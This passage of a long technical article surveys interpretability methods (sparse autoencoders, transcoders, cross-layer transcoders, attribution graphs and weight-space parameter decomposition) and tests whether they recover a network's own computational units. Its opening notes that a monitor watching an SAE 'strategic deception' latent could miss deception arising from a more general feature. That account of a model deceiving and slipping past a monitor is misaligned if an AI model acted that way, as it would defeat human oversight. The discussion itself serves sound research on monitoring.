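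An SAE trained on a model playing the games *Risk* and *Civilization* might find a latent for "strategic deception". The model itself may have only a more general feature for power dynamics, which sometimes leads to deception. Someone monitoring the latent would then miss deception that the general feature causes in other situations.

In toy models of superposition, researchers can recognise the features from the weights, because training has adjusted the weights to the features' directions. Large models might also treat their feature directions specially, for instance by suppressing small amounts of noise along them. This would produce plateaus, regions around each activation where small changes hardly affect the output.

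The evidence from GPT-2 is mixed. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* compares real activations with artificial ones built from latents. It confirms that the model is more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. Artificial activations behaved more like real ones when the researchers copied the statistics and geometry of the latents, so latents capture some of what the model responds to. But the artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, which suggests that real activations are more than "bags of SAE latents". Lee and Heimersheim found that latents from sparser SAEs had stronger effects on the output, so a latent's influence depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

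These experiments show that the model responds differently to realistic activations than to random ones. Heimersheim's test is harder to pass, because its invented directions should closely resemble the real ones. Directions from an arbitrary but reasonable way of dividing up the activations might affect the model as strongly as an SAE's latents do.

A reader of Chughtai and Bushnaq's post pointed out that a reliable test would be useful even if it couldn't find the network's own units directly. Researchers could use it to compare methods and keep the ones whose features pass. At present, a more flexible method may only be getting better at finding patterns in the data.

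## Do transcoders follow the network's computation?

Where an SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it has to imitate a step of the network's computation. If **x** is the MLP's input and **y** its output, a basic transcoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \Big\lVert \mathbf{y} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

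A transcoder is trained with the SAE's loss but a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through the MLPs of GPT-2 small in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. With SAEs, tracing how a latent before an MLP affects one after it means going through the neurons' nonlinearities, so the effect depends on the input. A transcoder's latents replace the neurons. If one latent writes along **d** and a later one reads along **e**, the strength of the direct link between them is just **d** · **e**.

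Transcoders trained separately for each layer tend to learn the same concept again and again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of seven steps in which every latent was about Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

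$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{k}$$

where **a**ᵏ contains the strengths of the latents that read at layer *k*, and *W* contains the directions they write to layer ℓ. The CLT reduced the seven steps about Copenhagen to latents in layer 1.

### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a CLT gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make this model's output exactly match the original's by adding back the CLT's error at each layer and token and holding the attention patterns at their original values. They draw the resulting network of latents, which has simple links, as an attribution graph.

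The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible next tokens and the errors. An edge's weight is the earlier latent's strength multiplied by its link to the later one, so a latent with strength 2 and a link of 0.5 contributes 1. The weights of a latent's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold is applied.

Error nodes represent the part of the computation that the CLT missed. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there. In one example, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

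Fixing the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why the model attends where it does. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, it answered "B". The graph showed that information had come from option B, but not why the model attended to that option.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" has several parallel paths. Early latents represent each number's last digit, its exact value and its approximate size. On one path, latents for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a latent for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with latents for totals around 92. The paths combine to give 95.

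The latent for the pair of endings works like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs such a step. Suppose a unit adds separate inputs for the two numbers and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two sums have the same combined total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it must also be active for at least one of those, even though neither equals 5. This applies to the model's neurons as well as to the CLT's latents.

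To test the graph, they reversed the sign of selected latents in the original model. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model answered 98, as would be expected if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment therefore supports separate paths for size and last digit more strongly than it supports any exact account of how the model computes the last digit.

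### Grouping latents by hand

Most boxes in such an account stand for several latents. In another prompt, where the model abbreviates "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's initial D matters there, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into a "supernode".

Grouping latents applies the third view in practice, because the researcher chooses a level of detail to suit the question. It is also necessary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs had even narrower latents. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

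They prefer groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction. This criterion is sensible but much weaker than causal abstraction, which requires that setting the group to a given value have a definite effect. A group that works for one prompt may also fail for another, where different latents are active.

### Does the replacement match the original?

Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When its outputs replaced those of the model's MLPs, with no error correction, the top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident. For Haiku, a CLT with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%.

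Agreement between the replacement and the original model depends heavily on the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own tasks. Even perfect agreement would not show that the replacement reached its answers in the same way as the original.

A better test is to make the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the influence of one latent on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72.

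These results make a graph a good source of hypotheses, especially about nearby steps. But most of the tests on individual circuits were coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of latents and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Testing latents one at a time is also problematic. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single CLT latent usually had no effect, which it attributes to redundancy.

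### A transcoder that learns a shortcut

Chris Olah, one of the researchers on the Anthropic study, argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders made the possible errors more serious. An SAE whose latents differ from the network's units may make the computation hard to follow, but a transcoder can clearly describe a computation the network never performed. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of the second problem.

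The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear 5% of the time. The transcoder learned an extra latent that detects **p** and writes **p** as the output:

$$\mathbf{p}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

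Here λ is a scale and *b* is a threshold. The latents for the first three numbers shifted so that they were off when **p** appeared.

The objective rewards the shortcut because it gives the same output with one active latent for **p**, while the faithful solution needs three. Olah found that the shortcut required both repetition and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two determined whether it formed.

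The network does not treat **p** specially, and small changes to the input reveal the difference. The table uses invented constants, λ = 1 and *b* = 2, and shows the first three outputs assuming no other latent becomes active.

| First three inputs | Network | Shortcut latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

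In the network, each input affects only its own output. In the shortcut, each affects all three. The Jacobian, the table of derivatives, records exactly this. At **p**, the two Jacobians for these three numbers are

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{shortcut}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's. Computing this penalty in full would take a lot of computation for a large model, but comparing how the two respond to small random changes in the input gives the same result on average. The penalty removed the shortcut, although the latents for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

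Olah presents this as preliminary work and notes two difficulties. First, a transcoder might match the network's Jacobian without following its computation, by learning latents that have steep slopes but are barely active. Such latents would change the transcoder's Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian will include weak by-products of this sharing, which a good transcoder should not reproduce.

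### Rotated curves and coloured shapes

A transcoder can also go wrong without memorising anything. In the earlier example of a layer that only rotates an unused curve, it can learn one latent per segment of the curve. The reader who raised that example also saw no reason why transcoders would separate colour from shape any better than SAEs do. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed with both points, though they still see transcoders as a step in the right direction.

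Matching the Jacobian would help with the rotation, because the layer responds to a change in any direction in the plane, whereas a transcoder with one active latent responds only to changes along the direction that latent reads. Such a transcoder would be wrong at most points off the curve even though it got every point on the curve right. A simpler remedy is a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map alongside the latents. The map could do the whole rotation, leaving nothing for the latents to explain. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) tested both kinds of transcoder and found that automated explanations of their latents were more accurate than explanations of SAE latents.

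The coloured shapes are a harder case. Suppose a layer copies four perpendicular directions for red, blue, square and circle. For a red square, the squared difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's is 3 if one combination latent is active, and 2 if separate latents for red and square are active. The lower score does not single out red and square, because any two perpendicular latents would also score 2. A layer that only copies its input treats all directions alike, so we cannot tell from its Jacobian which directions are the network's units.

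### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

Letting a latent write to many layers makes shortcuts easier. Ameisen and colleagues already saw a sign of this in the Copenhagen example. In the per-layer transcoders' graph, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph did not show this interaction.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a network whose steps they had set by hand. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether the first two differ from each other and the last two do too. The first layer makes the two comparisons, and the second combines the results.

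The trained cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but it had no active latents in the second layer. Its eight active latents all read the original inputs and wrote directly to both layers. Four of them each activated for one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes. In the real network, the answer depends on what the first layer passes to the second, so the CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table.

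The sparsity penalty encourages this because it depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the directions a latent writes. One latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers therefore counts as √2, or about 1.41, while two separate latents, each writing to one layer, would count as 2. For *N* layers, the totals are √*N* and *N*.

One reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unusual inputs, and wanted to see such inputs for the toy network. Lange and colleagues liked the idea but set a stricter standard, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different methods.

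Their evidence from real models fits the same pattern. In GPT-2 small, the CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs, with a small correction from memory. The CLT's graph looked like pure memorisation. When Lange and colleagues suppressed the verb latents, the model switched to "selling", and it changed similarly on a licence they had made up. This favours the per-layer account, but they acknowledge that the true circuit is unknown and the CLT could be right.

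One proposal is to penalize a latent separately for each layer it writes to. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers.

### Which latents are faithful?

*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, measured how closely transcoders matched the Jacobian of the 18-layer model and found that the match got worse as the transcoders grew. The mismatch arises partly because each active latent responds to only one direction of change, so 50 active latents can respond to at most 50 independent directions. Replacing the latents with small linear maps that switch on and off improved the match at the same sparsity, though Lindsey and colleagues found some of the maps hard to interpret. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a similar design and reports a better balance of sparsity and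 accuracy than transcoders.

In the most detailed test so far, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) examined individual latents in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many latents read and wrote in nearly the same directions as a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these neuron-like latents were often a small part of the dictionary but supplied about half or more of its activity.

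In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron-like latents, but only about 0.05 with all the others. The neuron-like latents were also more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared, and almost half of those were neuron-like.

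This is strong evidence that much of a transcoder does not follow the layer's computation closely, but the test favours neurons. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a latent that copies a neuron will match part of the Jacobian. If Olah is right about features spread over many neurons, a latent for such a feature could be correct and still match poorly.

A second comparison avoids this bias. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons, trained one linear map to correct their combined output, and put the result into the model. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Without the correction, neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction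 but has little effect on the model's predictions.

Transcoder latents isolated specific phrases much better than neurons did. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent was most active on the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. It is unclear whether Gemma itself treats these phrases as units. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested only small changes to inputs, and their work on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary.

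Another check is to replace the MLPs with transcoders one at a time, then all at once so that errors build up, and compare the network's performance in the two cases. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a perfectly faithful replacement would perform about equally well in both.

Addition offers a more direct comparison. Lindsey and colleagues consider the lookup-table account of Haiku's addition accurate in a sense, but think it misses the geometric structure of the numbers. Feucht and colleagues had found such a structure in Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 neurons carry out the computation. In transcoders for that model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that closely copied these neurons. Removing these latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other latents that wrote to the same part of activation space had a strong effect. Here the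 transcoder did follow the network's computation, mainly because its latents copied the network's own neurons.

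## Does decomposing the weights find the network's units?

A transcoder has a different structure from the layer it replaces, so it can compute the layer's outputs through steps the layer doesn't use. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's own weights into parts. Any selection of these parts is still a set of weights for the same network, with the same nonlinear steps. Researchers who think activations are the wrong starting point offer this method as an alternative, and Bushnaq is an author of all three main versions.

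The method assumes that a network doesn't use all of its weights on every input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but together they form a single direction in the space of all the network's weights. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output when the network uses the fact, but on other inputs a researcher could remove that part of the weights without affecting the output.

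### Four requirements

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which describes the latest full version, sets four requirements for the parts:

- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- The output stays the same whichever of the unneeded parts a researcher removes, wholly or partly and in any combination.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

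The fourth condition is essential because the whole network, counted as one part, would meet the first three. The second condition excludes a plain list of neurons, which Braun and colleagues call a perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long description.

The third requirement excludes lookup tables. One could invent a part for each training input that does nothing except produce the right output for that input, then add a leftover part to make the sum correct. The network would need only one part per input, but these parts would have nothing to do with how it works. They fail the requirement because leaving in the parts meant for other inputs spoils the output.

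### From attributions to random removal

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025, the same month as Chughtai and Bushnaq's post. It uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output, keeps a set number of the parts that contributed most, and runs the network on those alone. Training adjusts the parts so that this reduced network still gives the right output. The method therefore tests only one removal per input, that of all the other parts at once.

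Braun and colleagues tried decomposing the weights of three small networks. The first, from Elhage and colleagues, stores five features in two dimensions. The second computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 numbers with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. The third does the same with its neurons spread over two layers. In each case they recovered the mechanisms they expected, with small errors.

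The method was impractical for larger networks because each part took up as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to decide in advance how many parts to keep, and gradients can be an inaccurate measure of what matters.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey dealt with these problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads the activation along one direction and writes the result along another. For instance, a piece that reads along (1, 0) and writes along (0, 2) turns the activation (3, 5) into (0, 6). They trained a helper network to predict which pieces are needed for each input, so they didn't have to choose how many to keep, and they removed random amounts of the rest.

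The stochastic method matched the known directions in the five-feature network almost perfectly. It also succeeded on a harder version with an extra middle step that copies the two-dimensional activation unchanged. It could have used up to 20 pieces for that step but used two, the minimum for a two-dimensional copy, whereas a transcoder could keep splitting the step into narrower latents. The attribution-based method failed on this harder network.

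In the 50-neuron network, the two methods disagree about the output weights. The attribution-based method split them into about 100 parts, one for each function. The stochastic method found a single part made of 50 pieces that are all in use together. Bushnaq and colleagues think the stochastic method is correct and the attribution-based split came from a badly chosen setting. But they say they had been unsure which result to expect, so the correct answer to this test wasn't known in advance. The stochastic method also produced roughly one piece per function when they set one of its penalties too high. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this error largely disappeared after a small change to how the helper is trained, so a wrong split can evidently come from a technical detail.

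### How VPD works

Adversarial parameter decomposition, which its developers abbreviate to VPD, followed in May 2026 and was the first version to decompose a complete language model. It trains as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder Δ. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition.
2. Run the model on some text. A helper network reads the activations from every layer and gives each piece a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means the model needs the piece there, and 0 means it doesn't.
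3. Multiply each piece by a mask *m*, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the model again with the masked weights and compare its predictions with the original ones, using KL divergence. Do this with random values of *r*, and with values that an optimiser has adjusted to do as much damage as possible.
5. Adjust the pieces and the helper network to lower the loss.

The pieces and masks fit together like this:

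$$W = \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^\top + \Delta \qquad\qquad m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

Here **v** is the direction a piece reads and **u** is the direction it writes. If *g* is 1, the mask is always 1 and the piece stays. If *g* is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so training includes cases where the piece is present, absent or partly present. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

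The loss has five terms. Leaving out some averaging, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \sum_c n_c + \beta_4 \sum_c n_c \log_2(1+n_c) + \beta_5 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

where *n*꜀ is the sum of *g*꜀ᵖ for piece *c* over all the tokens in a batch. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings *n*꜀ closer to a simple count of the tokens where the model needs the piece. The first two terms penalise changed predictions under adversarial and random masks. The third keeps the number of needed pieces low, and the last keeps the remainder small.

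The fourth term discourages a piece from doing two unrelated jobs. A piece that the model needs at 100 tokens adds 100 × log₂ 101, or about 666, to the term. Two pieces that it needs at 50 tokens each add about 567 together, so separating the jobs makes the term smaller. The developers settled on this formula largely by trial and error, and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

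The dimensions in the paper imply that the helper network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. Nobody has explained how the helper works, so the masks are the only check on its estimates of which pieces the model needs.

### Why splitting a feature is costly

The coloured shapes show why it matters that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination. Suppose a layer copies four numbers, the amounts of red, blue, square and circle, so a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0). The obvious split has four pieces that each copy one number, and a red square needs two of them.

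A split into four pieces, one for each combination, seems better. One piece reads and writes the direction midway between red and square, and can copy a red square on its own. The other three do the same for their combinations. The table assumes that the unneeded pieces are off, but VPD also tests what happens when some of them stay on.

| Unneeded pieces left on | Output for a red square |
|---|---|
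| none | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| red circle | (1.5, 0, 1, 0.5) |
| blue square | (1, 0.5, 1.5, 0) |
| blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| all three | (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) |

The red-circle piece responds to the red in a red square and adds some circle to the output. With a separate piece for each property, the output for a red square is always (1, 0, 1, 0), because the blue and circle pieces contribute nothing. An SAE or transcoder avoids the problem because its latents, unlike pieces of a weight matrix, have their own thresholds, which keep "red circle" off when a red square appears.

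Shrinking the combination pieces so that they add up to the correct total would not help, because the red-square piece would then copy only part of a red square, and the layer would need the other pieces to supply the rest. The same conflict arises whenever a decomposition splits one broad piece into many narrow, overlapping ones.

### A language model with 10,000 pieces

The developers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces. After training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The model needed about 2% of the live pieces, or 205, on a typical token.

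To test for feature splitting, they repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose eightfold. This count uses a different criterion, that a piece is active at least once every million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also stayed about the same. When they enlarged transcoders for the same model from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, nearly all the additional latents came into use. They report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed.

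VPD also works on attention, which Ameisen and colleagues' graphs held fixed and did not explain. In the second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights make the model attend to the last few tokens. Both pieces span several attention heads and are used at almost every token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece in that layer had little effect.

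Another experiment shows that the adversarial masks matter in practice. After "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. When the developers removed every piece that seemed unneeded, the remaining 14 were enough to predict the bracket. These 14 failed completely when an adversary could partly restore the removed pieces. A graph that took the adversary into account had 162 pieces for the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "u".

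Removing the second layer's attention output pieces from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. In the larger graph, the same removal lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but left it at almost 1 when all the supposedly unneeded pieces were off. The simple test of turning those pieces off together would have wrongly suggested that the attention pieces don't matter. This also casts doubt on circuits that other researchers have found by removing everything else at once.

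### How much of the model the pieces preserve

The decomposition loses a good deal of the model's ability. One way to measure the loss is by the fraction of the original training needed to produce a model as good as the decomposed one.

| Pieces kept | Prediction loss | Share of training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
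| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

These figures are not bad by the standards of the field, given that GPT-4's 16-million-latent SAE recovered 10% of the training compute after replacing only one layer. But the models are very different, and the developers warn that the comparison assumes both were trained about equally efficiently. A description that recovers a tenth of the training compute also still misses much of what the model learned.

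The third requirement is also only partly met. The next table shows how far the model's predictions move from its original predictions as an adversary gets more steps to find a damaging combination of masks.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most about 11. So with 160 steps, the adversary can make the model much worse than guessing, even when it leaves unchanged every piece that the helper marks as fully needed.

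The developers argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a layer that uses superposition, each idle circuit may add a little noise. Suppose 50 of them add 0.01 to a number and another 50 subtract 0.01. The noise cancels, but an adversary who removes only the second group shifts the number by 0.5. This is a fair objection to demanding complete robustness, but the developers have no satisfying answer to how much is enough, and they expect that substantially more robustness is achievable.

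### The comparison with transcoders

With standard training, VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders at the same sparsity, under three ways of counting active parts. VPD had an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the output of each layer.

The developers therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well, and VPD's lead disappeared. When tested the way they were trained, the best transcoders increased the prediction loss by less than VPD did. One set of per-layer transcoders raised it by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

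The transcoders did much worse when the test conditions differed from those in training. Transcoders trained on the model's original activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received activations that earlier transcoders had distorted. Those trained on distorted activations failed when given the original ones, which suggests that they had learned to correct each other's errors. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested.

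A faithful replacement should perform about equally well either way, so this result counts in VPD's favour. But the evidence is weaker because VPD's random masks had already exposed it to similar disturbances during training. VPD's developers also ran the comparison themselves. Bussmann, who co-wrote the study that cast doubt on canonical units, trained the transcoders.

Like transcoder graphs, VPD's graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given input, but one can't calculate the model's output from them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* states that explaining such a graph does not explain the computation. That would require an account of how the pieces interact in the neurons' nonlinear steps, and the developers have only preliminary results on this.

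### Editing the model by hand

If a piece is a real part of the mechanism, changing it should change the behaviour predictably. The developers found a piece in the third layer that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit raised the probability of "o" where the model was completing an emoticon.

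The developers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples produced the new behaviour with fewer side effects than the edit on both nearby and unrelated text. With only ten examples, LoRA still did better on nearby text, but the edit did better on unrelated text. The developers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked.

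Fine-tuning therefore remains the better tool when examples are available. But the experiment also gave modest support to the interpretation, because a merely plausible label would not have been enough to identify which direction to replace.

### Decomposing only part of a model

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports a more demanding edit, made with a variant of the method that takes less compute. The variant decomposes only the weights that matter for text the researcher chooses, and the pieces have to reproduce the model's predictions on that text. A catch-all part handles other text, and an adversary removes it when the model processes the chosen text. Sharkey also worked on VPD, so this is not an independent test.

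One study decomposed the weights of a 12-layer model that completes two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". This produced 248 pieces, some specific to one line. Removing the line-specific pieces erased both completions and barely changed the model's output on other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then chose two pairs of pieces, each with one piece for numpy and one for pandas, and swapped the directions that the pieces in each pair write. The model now completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", including in ordinary code. Its predictions on most other text hardly changed, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the best result from many attempts.

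This exchange is better evidence than the emoticon edit. Training doesn't reward pieces for still working after an exchange, so the success suggests that they connect the recognition of each line to its completion. However, both completions are short, memorised sequences, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect facts about the world to be harder to edit.

In the four-layer model, they also extracted the pieces for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. Running the model with only these 1,638 pieces roughly preserved its behaviour on CSS, while its predictions for other languages collapsed.

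The extracted set may still be incomplete. If a model does the same job in two places, one copy can be enough to reproduce its output, and the penalty on needed pieces encourages the decomposition to drop the other. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network with two such copies, and their method missed many of the redundant pieces. They also found preliminary signs of this problem in the CSS decomposition. No current version of parameter decomposition solves it, so someone trying to remove every trace of a fact from a model could miss a copy.

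### What a stable count shows

The number of pieces in use hardly changes with the number available, as expected if the network had a fixed set of units. With SAEs and transcoders, the number in use does change. However, the decomposition could use the same number of pieces each time without finding the same pieces.

The VPD team trained five more decompositions that differed only in their random seed. For each piece, they found the most similar piece in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

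| Method | Average similarity of closest matches |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD, groups of related pieces | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |

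VPD scored well above its untrained starting point, where whole pieces had a similarity of about 0.01. But its scores were far below those of two identical lists, and standard transcoders were much more consistent.

Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that a mechanism with several dimensions can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways, and only the sum of the pieces is meaningful. Comparing groups of pieces should remove this ambiguity, but the groups matched little better than single pieces did. The developers had not tuned the grouping carefully, so we can't tell from this result whether the underlying mechanisms match.

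Low similarity also makes the evidence on splitting harder to interpret. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest run, compared with 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder when matched against a larger one. But VPD pieces were generally not very similar across runs, so some of the other pieces may have had no close match at all.

The coloured shapes show that the number of pieces can be stable even when the pieces are the wrong units. The four requirements ruled out a piece for every combination, but they allow another odd split of the copying layer, with one piece each for red squares, red circles and blue squares. Each of those objects needs only its own piece. A blue circle needs all three, because it equals a red circle plus a blue square minus a red square, and pieces can contribute negative amounts. A fourth piece, which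 reads zero on all four objects, makes the pieces add up to the layer's weights.

In this split, every unneeded piece reads exactly zero, so removing any combination of them has no effect. An object needs 1.5 pieces on average, compared with 2 when each property has its own piece. All else equal, VPD's loss would therefore be lower for this split, even if the later layers used colour and shape separately. This advantage depends on the example being small. With four colours and four shapes, the same kind of split would need slightly more than two pieces per object, so separate pieces for colour and shape would have the lower loss. But making more pieces available would not reveal when VPD had chosen the wrong split.

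The number of pieces also depends on the data. For the numpy and pandas lines in the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 pieces, while the same lines activate 1,708 pieces of the full decomposition. When two pieces are always in use together on the chosen text, the targeted method can merge them. Vigouroux and Sharkey conclude that researchers must choose text that separates the components "at the desired granularity". The full decomposition has the same weakness on a larger scale. It distinguishes circuits by when the model uses them, so it could not separate circuits that are all in use at every token.

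The stable count is therefore good evidence that VPD avoids one particular fault, but weak evidence that its pieces are the network's own units. The exchange of "np" and "pd" is better evidence that they are, though only for a handful of pieces. The developers are also cautious about whether such units exist. In 2025, Braun and colleagues wrote of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says one would first have to accept that they exist in networks larger than toy models. It also suggests that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful. If so, even a perfect version of the method would not identify a unique set of units.

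## What does a mismatch cost in practice?

Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that a mismatched dictionary could mislead people even in a modest task such as monitoring, while the commenter who defended dictionaries expects less harm. The examples so far suggest that the harm depends on the task.

| Purpose | What the researcher needs | Does the dictionary have to match the network's own units? |
|---|---|---|
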